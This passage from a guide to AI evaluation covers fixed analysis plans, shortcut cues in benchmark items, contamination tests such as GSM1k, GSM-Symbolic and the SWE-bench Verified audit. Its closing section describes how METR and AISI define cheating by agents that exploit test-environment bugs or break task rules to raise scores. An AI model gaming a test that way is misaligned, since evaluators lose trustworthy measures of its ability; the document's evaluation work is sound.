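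The clearer mistake is comparing scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9%, which many reports compared with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

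### Fixing the plan before seeing the results

An evaluator who chooses how to group the items after seeing the results can often find a group that looks bad by chance. Suppose a system performs equally well everywhere, and the evaluator checks 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of looking significantly worse by luck. The chance that at least one group does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Burnell and colleagues advise naming the important features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

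The evaluator has the same freedom with weights, pass marks, harnesses and the number of attempts, and should fix those too. *Evaluation Cards* collected 730 recommended practices from 52 studies and sorted them into five groups. Two of the groups, design and "before execution", cover work done before the system runs. The review left out tests of AI agents, for which researchers have only recently begun to develop standards.

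Strategy is a partial exception. The evaluator can't label it in advance, but can write the labelling rules beforehand and have people apply them later without knowing which answers were right.

Evaluators with a fixed plan can still look for surprises. If they notice afterwards that a model often fails on problems about time zones, the finding is exploratory, and they can write new time-zone problems to test it.

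Suppose a school district wants to offer pupils a language model as a mathematics tutor, and plans to test it with GSM8K and some new problems. It decides that "usually" means at least 80% of the time. Its plan might look like this:

| Claim | Strata | Reason for the split | Minimum items | Fixed before results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can solve word problems | New problems, split into answers worked out and answers reached another way | A lucky guess doesn't show the ability | 30 new problems in total | Rules for deciding that an answer was worked out |
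| It usually solves English homework problems | Short, medium and long problems | The mix in homework differs from the mix in the test | 97 of each length | Homework shares of 50%, 30% and 20%; pass mark of 80% |
| It will solve new problems | Published and newly written problems | It may have seen the published ones | 193 of each kind | How writers match the difficulty; whether the model has a calculator |
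| It works for every pupil | English and Spanish versions at each length | An average could hide failure in one combination | 97 in each combination | Pass mark of 70% in every combination; who checks the translations |

The first minimum allows for a weak model. A model that can solve one new problem in ten has about a 4% chance of failing all 30.

The others come from the standard error formula, assuming 50% accuracy, where uncertainty is greatest. With 97 problems, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the score. The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone, so the district needs 193 problems of each kind to measure the gap between published and new problems with the same precision. This comparison is worth the extra problems because Bean and colleagues report that models have done significantly worse on newly written problems similar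 to GSM8K's. The district can test the claim using the score on the new problems, and use the gap to estimate how much the published problems overstate performance.

The district can meet all these minimums with 900 items. It could write 300 new problems, 100 of each length, translate them into Spanish, and add 300 published problems with the same mix of lengths. Using the same problems in both languages keeps the mathematics equally difficult. The speech-recognition study used a similar control when it asked speakers to say the same words.

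The district gets an overall score for English homework by weighting the score for each length by its share of homework. At worst, the interval extends 6.0 points either side, compared with 5.7 if the district had drawn 300 problems in the same proportions as the homework. The equal split makes the overall score only slightly less precise and lets the district measure the long problems much better. If accuracy is similar at every length, the model needs to score about 85% for the whole interval to be above the 80% pass mark.

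## Testing whether items can be passed by a shortcut

The school district's plan separates published problems from new ones because a model may remember the published answers. A new problem can also give away its answer. If a multiple-choice question has three short options and one long, carefully qualified one, a test-taker may pick the right option without reading the question. Evaluators can use three tests to look for such giveaways.

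### How a system learns a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a small neural network they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. Its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify the objects by their location instead of their appearance.

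At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller and so had fewer). All three also give the right answers on new pictures of the same kind, so to tell the rules apart, the researchers needed test pictures on which the answers differ.

In the example, a shortcut was both available and used. A shortcut is available if the items contain a cue that predicts the answer, and it is used if a particular system relied on that cue. The first two tests below look for available shortcuts, and the third can show that a system used one.

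Geirhos and colleagues also adapt a rule from animal psychology, under which a system gets no credit for a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result equally well. They give the example of rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. The apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

### Taking away the part of the input that matters

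The simplest test removes something that the task should require and checks whether the system still does better than chance.

1. Choose the part to remove, such as the question or the image.
2. Leave everything else alone. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark of questions about images, removes the image but keeps the same prompt and scoring rules. In another condition, it removes the question and keeps the image and any answer options.
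3. Tell the model to guess. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, told models to use any strategy necessary. With a more standard prompt, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from the choices alone fell from 48% to 41%. Such drops came mainly from models declining to answer.
4. Compare the score with chance. On 1,000 four-option items, pure guessing will usually score between 22% and 28%. If one answer is more common than the others, always giving that answer is the fairer baseline.

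Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 language models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. When shown only the answer choices, every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% this way on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

Models can answer many benchmark questions about images without seeing the image. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave five models only the text of 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks and sampled eight answers to each. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some questions were worded so that only one answer was plausible, and others needed only general knowledge.

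Some benchmarks pass this test. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that removing the image lowered six open models' scores by between 34 and 61 percentage points on the easiest kind of question in its benchmark.

A low score on the reduced input doesn't rule out a shortcut, though. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA, a model that accepts images, did consistently worse on text-only questions than Vicuna, the language model inside it. A model can therefore fail without an image because it handles missing images badly, even if the text gives the answer away. Evaluators can check for this by running a text-only model on the same items. The reduced-input test also misses cues that depend on two parts of an item together, such as a correct option that repeats an unusual word from the question.

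### Training a classifier on what is left

A model that hasn't been trained on a benchmark may not use a cue that it would learn from training. The second test therefore trains a simple classifier on the reduced input and scores it on held-out items.

The best-known early example comes from natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the second sentence alone, known as the hypothesis. It labelled about 67% of one standard dataset correctly and 53% of another, whereas guessing would get about a third right. People writing contradictions had often used words such as "nobody" and "no", so the classifier could recognise many contradictions without seeing the first sentence.

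Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model given only the answer options, without the question or the image, reached 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Each item has ten options, so chance accuracy is 10%.

A classifier can also show where a cue came from. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a model detects unanswerable questions. In one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, a classifier perfectly separated answerable from unanswerable items using only the question text. The benchmark's creators had made the unanswerable items by removing options or using standard templates, which left traces in the text. On the paper's own benchmark, classifiers given only the question or only the image scored about 48%, no better than guessing between two labels.

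*What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post by shash42, calls the result of such a test a lower bound on the shortcuts in a benchmark. A high score shows that the reduced input predicts the answers, but a score near chance doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a better classifier might find them. The evaluator must also keep related items together when dividing them into training and test sets. Otherwise, the classifier may recognise an image from training, and its score will overstate how well the cue predicts the answers.

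### Making the cue point to the wrong answer

In the third test, the evaluator names a suspected cue and builds two sets of items. On matched items the cue points to the right answer, and on mismatched items it points to a wrong one. The two sets should otherwise be as similar as possible. A system that ignores the cue should do equally well on both.

Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Standard image classifiers of the time labelled it an elephant. Such pictures suit this test because people can easily give the right answer, so researchers can compare people's answers with the classifiers' labels.

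In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS to check whether natural language inference models relied on a shortcut. They suspected that models judged a second sentence to follow from the first whenever all its words appeared in the first. That shortcut fails for "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer". BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on a standard test. On HANS, where guessing would have scored 50%, it scored at least 95% on each type of item where the shortcut gave the right answer and at most 16% on each type where it gave the wrong one.

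Waterbirds, from the same year, does this with images. Sagawa and colleagues pasted birds onto backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A classifier trained in the usual way averaged about 97% accuracy but scored only 60% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average was high because pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds had little weight in it.

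Under simple assumptions, the gap between matched and mismatched items shows how often a system follows the cue. Suppose it follows the cue on a share c of items and otherwise answers with accuracy a. Then:

**matched accuracy = c + (1 − c)a**

**mismatched accuracy = (1 − c)a**

Subtracting a system's accuracy on mismatched items, where the cue points to a wrong answer, from its accuracy on matched items, where the cue points to the right one, gives the share of items on which it follows the cue. If a system scores 90% on matched items and 60% on mismatched ones, it follows the cue on 30% of items, and its accuracy on the rest is 60/70, or about 86%. This works only if the two sets are equally difficult apart from the cue and the system follows the cue equally often in both. If people also do worse on the mismatched items, those items may simply be harder.

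### Why 45% can't be subtracted from 80%

Suppose a system answers 100 four-option items, getting 45 right when shown only the choices and 80 right when shown the full items. The difference doesn't show that it really solved only 35.

Suppose a system sees only the answer choices for 100 four-choice items and gets 45 right. If it can identify k answers from the choices and guesses the rest at random, then k + (100 − k)/4 = 45, so k is about 27. The other 18 right answers are lucky guesses and aren't evidence of flaws in the items.

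The system may also have solved the 27 giveaway items properly when it had the question. Results for each item narrow this down. They might look like this:

| | Right from choices alone | Wrong from choices alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the full item | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong with the full item | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The system answered 40 of the 55 items in the middle column (73%) correctly when given the question. If it used the cue on all 27 giveaway items, and those items are otherwise no easier than the rest, it should score about 73% after the items are rewritten to remove the cues. If it solved all 27 from the question, it should still score 80%. Both scores are more than twice the 35% obtained by subtraction.

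An evaluator can't draw up this table from the two totals alone, because the number of items right in both conditions could be anything from 25 to 45. So it is worth recording each item's result in both conditions.

### An available shortcut may go unused

The main objection to the first two tests is that a system may not need the cue when it has the whole item. A student who could guess an answer from the options may still read the question and work it out.

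Answering from the choices alone can even require the ability that the item tests. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read the reasoning that three models wrote when given only the choices. The models sometimes relied on shallow cues, for example picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question on ARC, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they got wrong.

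When the same models were given the full items, shallow cues usually appeared in their written reasoning after they had solved the problem. This suggests the cues weren't responsible for the answers, although written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) builds this distinction into a tool for checking multiple-choice benchmarks. A panel of three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, sees only the choices for each item, picks an answer and guesses the missing question. The tool flags the item for a shortcut only if the panel's answer is right and its guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the panel passed 83% of the items from the choices alone, but the tool flagged only 6%. Another language model judges whether the questions match.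 The best judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, so some of the flags will be wrong.

They then gave the full items from 12 benchmarks to ten models and split the results in two ways:

| How the items were split | Accuracy on items with the property | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|
| The panel passed the item from its choices | 84.5% | 69.0% |
| The panel passed it without working out the question | 77% | 77% |

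The apparent advantage of more than 15 points from shortcuts in the top row disappears when the split counts only the items that the panel passed without finding the question. The advantage probably reflects that some items are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. *From Small to Large* (2026) raises the same possibility for medical benchmarks, where the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer choices.

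The models may have used the cues even though the figures in the bottom row are equal, because the flagged items might have been harder, with the cues making up the difference. The models scored lower on flagged items than on the others on TruthfulQA (60% against 78%), but higher on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions (53% against 47%). Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that three models answering SuperGPQA items without reasoning first did about as well without the question as with it. Models therefore seem more likely to be using a shortcut on SuperGPQA than on TruthfulQA.

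Both rows depend on which items the panel could pass from the choices alone, and three of the ten tested models were on the panel. For the other seven, the splits don't show which items each model could itself pass that way. To test a particular system, an evaluator should run it on the choices alone, then change the items it passes so that the cue points to a wrong option. If the system still answers the changed items correctly when given the full question, it didn't need the cue.

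Balepur, Desai and Rudinger changed one option in a question asking what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The original options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle. This shows how to remove a cue. But they changed only one item and the model didn't see the question, so the result doesn't show how often models use such cues when they can read the question.

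shash42 argues that an available shortcut matters even if no current model uses it. Once people treat a benchmark as a measure of progress, developers look for the easiest way to raise the score, and training can find the cue for them. A later model may then gain ten points by learning the cue and look more capable than it is. This is a good reason to repeat the tests for each new model, but not to mark down the current one.

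### What to do with flagged items

An evaluator can drop the flagged items, rewrite them or report them separately.

**Dropping** the items that a model can pass from partial input usually lowers the score, even if the system never used a cue, because those items tend to be easy. In the worked example, dropping all 45 items that the system passed from the choices, including the 18 that it only guessed, would lower its score from 80% to 73%. On a test ten times the size, the standard error would rise from 1.3 to 1.9 points, because only 550 of the 1,000 items would be left.

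Every system should be scored on the same reduced test, so a fixed panel should decide which items to drop, preferably without including the systems being compared. Otherwise, each system loses the items it happened to do well on. shash42 describes an extreme case where a benchmark's creators keep only the 30% of items that one model got wrong. That model then scores 0%, while an equally good model with unrelated errors would score 70%.

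Dropping items seems to affect scores more than rankings. The ten models in *BenchMarker* kept the same order without the flagged items. Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7% of their items because models could often answer them without the image, then removed others that were too easy or faulty. The average score fell by 20.3%, but the ranking of 27 models hardly changed. But the filters changed what the test covered. They kept 96% of ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual puzzles, and only 15.7% of MMMU, so visual puzzles count for more in the new average.

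**Rewriting** items keeps the subject matter but can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro revises MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by adding wrong options written by language models. The ten models averaged 79% on the original and 63% on the revision, yet BenchMarker flagged 12% of the items in each for shortcuts. It also found that the share of items with a correct option marked as wrong rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one item had "zero" as its correct answer and "does not change" as a wrong one. A lower score after a rewrite can therefore mean that the marking got worse. Evaluators should have people check the new items and then repeat the shortcut tests.

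Removing the answer options removes any cues in them, but a person or model then has to mark the written answers. *From Small to Large* did this with medical questions and used a language model as the marker. The average gap between smaller models and their larger counterparts grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so the multiple-choice scores had understated it.

**Reporting separately** keeps the overall score of 80% and adds the scores for the 45 items that the system passed from the answer choices alone (89%) and the other 55 (73%). The overall score stays comparable with earlier results, and readers can see how much of it comes from items that are weak evidence of ability. The 16-point difference isn't necessarily the effect of the shortcut, since the 45 items may be easier for other reasons.

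Reporting scores on these items separately is the best default for an existing benchmark, because it keeps every item and doesn't assume that the system used the shortcut. Rewriting the items is worth the effort for a benchmark that developers will train towards for years. Dropping them makes most sense for items that can't be repaired, such as a question about a picture that anyone could answer without seeing the picture.

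## Separating remembered answers from solved problems

A system that already has the answer to a test item can earn credit without solving it, even if the item is well written and contains no clues. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data, or in anything the system can access during the test. Evaluators usually look for it by comparing the system's score on published items with its score on items whose answers it is unlikely to have seen.

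### How answers reach a system

Exact copies of test items get into training data because benchmark authors publish them online and developers train on much of the web. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing can leak items too, because anyone testing a commercial model has to send it every question, and the company may log the questions and later train on them. Training on an exact copy mainly helps the system answer that one item.

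A near-copy of a test problem can improve performance on more problems than an exact copy can. If the training data includes a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers, the system may do better on the test item and on every other version of it. Near-copies are also harder to keep out of the training data. Developers commonly remove training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this can miss a reworded problem.

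A system with web access may look up the answer during the test. It can do this even for items written after its training ended, and the gain in score disappears when the evaluator switches off access.

A score can also rise without any leak, for example if developers write training problems in the style of a benchmark or release whichever version of a model scores best on it.

Changing the numbers in a problem makes a remembered answer useless, but the system may still benefit from a near-copy. Testing only on recent problems makes remembered answers unlikely, but doesn't stop web searches. Evaluators therefore use several comparisons, and each depends on an assumption:

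| Comparison | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Published problems and newly written ones | GSM1k | The new problems are equally hard and not in the training data |
| Each problem and a copy with new names and numbers | GSM-Symbolic | The new numbers are no harder to work with |
| Each problem and a similar-looking one that needs a different method | MATH-Perturb | The evaluator can tell misapplied memories from failures on harder mathematics |
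| Problems from before and after a training cut-off | LiveCodeBench | The cut-off date is right and the later problems are no harder |

### New problems and recent problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K. To match GSM8K, they asked for the same mix of solution lengths and discarded some problems so that the answers were about as large.

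They then checked whether GSM1k was comparable to GSM8K. People asked to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8K problems succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models too old to have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

The worst-affected models in 2024 scored 8% lower on the new problems than on the original ones. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, so it was not relying only on memorized answers.

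A model whose score does not drop on new problems may still have seen the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

Writing new problems takes a lot of work, so some evaluators use dates instead. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, records each contest problem's release date so that evaluators can split the problems at a model's training cut-off. The Codeforces test of GPT-4 described earlier used such a split. According to Truong and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would be on the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000.

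That rules out luck, but the recent problems could have been harder. Evaluators can check this by looking at how many human contestants solved each problem. The published cut-off date may also be unreliable, because a developer may go on training a model after that date.

New problems don't stay new once people start using them, so Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing how the test was designed and what evidence supports it, so that outsiders can still judge it.

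### Changing each problem

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. One problem involves 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. Its template keeps the story and the steps but replaces the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models.

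Phi-2 dropped from 53% on the original problems to 41.4% on the new versions, and Gemma2-9b-it from 87% to 79.1%. GPT-4o barely changed (95% to 94.9%), and o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation and also hypothesised that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

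In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and had mathematically trained PhD students write two variants of each. The original problem's method still solves the simple variant. The hard variant looks almost the same as the original but needs a different, more difficult method.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
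|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The simple and hard variants both have different answers from the original problems, so a remembered answer is wrong on either. The two strongest models in the table did about as well on the simple variants as on the originals, which suggests that remembered answers contributed little to their scores. All four models did much worse on the hard variants, but that drop doesn't measure memory because those problems are harder by design.

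### Counting the pairs that changed

When every original problem has its own variant, the evaluator should compare them in pairs. Let b be the number of pairs where the system is right only on the original, c the number where it is right only on the variant, and n the total number of pairs. Then:

**drop = (b − c) / n**

**standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n**

Suppose a system attempts 500 pairs:

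| | Right on the variant | Wrong on the variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Wrong on the original | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 365 | 135 | 500 |

The model scores 80% on the 500 original problems and 73% on their variants. It solves 60 problems only in their original form and 25 only in their variant form, so the drop is (60 − 25)/500, or 7 percentage points. The standard error is √(85 − 2.45)/500, or 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 3.4 to 10.6 points.

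Treating the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of problems would give a standard error of 2.7 points and an interval of 1.8 to 12.2. Pairing is more precise here because the system tends to do well or badly on the same problems in both versions.

The system got 25 problems right only on the variant, where a remembered answer can't help, so some results change between versions for reasons other than memory. The 60 problems it got right only on the original are therefore not a count of remembered answers. The net drop of 35 isn't one either, because the system might have solved some of the remembered problems anyway. If it could have solved none of them, 35 remembered answers would explain the drop. If it could have solved 73% of them, as it does with the variants, explaining the drop would take about 130 remembered answers.

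The formula needs changing when each original problem has several variants. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 variants but only 100 original problems, and 50 versions of one problem provide less information than 50 different problems. The evaluator should average the scores on each problem's variants, subtract that average from the original's score, and calculate the standard error from the spread of the 100 differences. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

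Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops in most models by testing whether each model's 50 GSM-Symbolic scores differed from its original score. Their test treated the original score as exact, although a score of 88% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3 points. They acknowledge that their results would not be significant if the test allowed for this uncertainty.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that treats all versions of a problem as related. The change was significant in 8. The other 12 may also have been affected, because 100 original problems may be too few to detect a small drop.

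### Other reasons for a drop

Even a clear drop in score doesn't prove that a model remembered answers, because the variants may be harder. In the toy problem, the original total is 62, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic errors, even when a model has set up the calculation correctly.

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* estimates how much the choice of numbers matters by measuring two models' accuracy at addition. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right was 86.6% with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama-3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate comes from a single template, so it shows only that arithmetic errors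 could explain much of a drop.

Długosz and colleagues checked the whole set and found that the variants did contain larger numbers. When they controlled for this, the drop remained significant in only 4 of the 8 models. They also had the models write short programs so that a computer did the arithmetic. This made Phi-2's drop no longer significant, whereas only rewording the worked examples in the prompt had not. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. All 20 models were small, open models from 2024 or earlier.

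Many models' scores dropped on GSM-Symbolic, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the models all answered the same 100 problems and the same variants. If those variants happened to be difficult, all the scores would drop.

The best way to check for harder variants is to find problems the system shouldn't have seen and change those too. MATH makes this possible because it has a training half, which developers may use, and a test half, which they should keep out of training. Huang and colleagues changed problems from both. These are the scores on the originals and the simple variants:

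| Model | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% → 7.3% | 5.2% → 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1% → 35.4% | 24.3% → 26.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% → 57.3% | 67.0% → 60.0% |

MetaMath lost 25 points on the problems from the training half and nothing on those from the test half. Harder variants can't easily explain this, because the same people changed both halves under the same rules. Llama shows a smaller version of the pattern. Claude dropped on both halves, which could mean that the variants were a little harder for it, that its training data included both halves (both are public), or that the drop was due to chance. The test half has only 115 problems, and Claude's drop there is a net loss of 8 problems.

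A rewritten problem can also be faulty. In another part of their study, Mirzadeh and colleagues added details meant to be irrelevant. One problem was to count the kiwis Oliver picked over three days, with the added detail that five were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. With such details added, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their altered problems, so the rerun used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy again fell sharply. But many of the added details could reasonably change the answer, such as a note that officials later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the details as irrelevant. On those problems, accuracy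 dropped by between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

This is good evidence that faulty items caused most of the drop in the rerun, but using a language model as the judge could hide a real weakness. If GPT-5.5 wrongly labels a detail as relevant, the filter removes that problem, and other models may well make the same mistake on it. A more lenient filter, using Claude Opus, kept 36% of the problems and also left no clear drop. A human check of a sample would be more convincing. The rerun also doesn't show whether current models do worse when only the numbers change, because its filtered comparison tested added details.

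### Remembering a method

Unlike a remembered answer, which works on one problem, a remembered method works on every problem of the same kind. A pupil who has memorised the formula for the area of a triangle still has to recognise when to use it, find the right lengths and do the calculation. Most mathematics tests are meant to measure these skills, so applying a memorised formula is an intended method.

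Whether a model should get credit for using methods it learned from thousands of similar problems depends on the claim the score supports. A school that wants help with standard homework has no reason to object, but a laboratory that wants new proofs does, because a high score on familiar types of problem is weak evidence that a model can find them. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a "novel" goal, so they are less willing than the school would be to give credit for familiar steps.

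Remembering a method becomes a fault when the system uses it where it doesn't fit. In one MATH-Perturb problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three are sitting next to each other. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12.

The hard variant puts the presenters in order and requires the first to sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle, which is true in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

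Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models, all on hard variants of problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, and the rest to ordinary causes such as miscalculations and missed cases. These shares are rough because the samples are so small. The researchers also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could make it do worse on the hard variant, because it might copy the solution without noticing what had changed.

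An evaluator can use simple variants of a problem to test for remembered answers, and hard variants to test whether the system notices when a familiar method no longer works. Comparing scores on the hard variants with scores on unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty would help separate a failure to notice from a general lack of mathematical skill.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The AI system gets a description of a fault and has to change the code to fix it. It passes if its change satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two problems with the benchmark and explains why the company stopped publishing scores on it.

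First, many tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't named in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

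OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. The audit didn't measure how many of the 362 problems outside it are flawed. If nobody could pass those 82 without knowing the original fix, a model that didn't know the fixes could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

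OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the items. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini gave details of the fix, including line numbers, from only the problem's identifier.

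Flawed tests lower a system's score by rejecting correct fixes that differ from the original, while contamination raises the score of a system that remembers the original. Both can affect the same problem, because a system that remembers the original fix can pass a test that unfairly requires it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had added it.

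OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro and reports that the best pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better programming, contamination or both could explain the rise, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which.

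### What partial recall shows

A model that quotes an unusual comment from the original fix has almost certainly seen that fix or a copy of it, but one that describes the fix in general terms may only have guessed well. GPT-5.2 produced one fix after a hint that the program shouldn't search its database when the username is missing, and a competent programmer could have worked out most of it from that hint.

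A model's recall of some problems doesn't show how many others it has seen. OpenAI published striking examples, but not the share of the 500 problems that each model could recall. To estimate that share, an evaluator could question a model about 100 of the problems, chosen at random. If the model recalled 30, the share of all 500 it could recall under the same questioning would probably be between 20% and 40%. The share it has seen could be higher, because it may not recall every problem it has seen.

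The questions can also reveal the answer, especially when the questioner has the original fix, as GPT-5 did. OpenAI used another model to check its strongest examples for this. Evaluators can also ask the same kinds of questions about fixes written after the model's training ended. Any apparent recall of those fixes must come from guessing or from the questions.

Evidence that a model remembers test problems also doesn't show how much that memory raised its score. Zhang and colleagues used the probability that a model would generate GSM8K's text as a rough sign of exposure, and found only a modest correlation (0.36) between that probability and the drop in score on new problems. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although they gave the text a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd gave the text a fairly low probability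 but had one of the largest drops, perhaps because its training had exposed it to the reasoning steps without the problems themselves.

An evaluator who finds that a model can recall some items should therefore keep the others in the analysis and directly measure how recall affects the model's score. For a programming benchmark, the evaluator could write new problems in the same projects, with tests that accept any correct fix, and compare the model's scores on the old and new problems.

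## Identifying the method a system used

To split a score by strategy, evaluators first need a rule for which methods are legitimate. They then have to judge how the model reached each answer.

### Cheating and shortcuts

Organisations define cheating differently when they test AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a route that the task shouldn't permit. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI adds that the label doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

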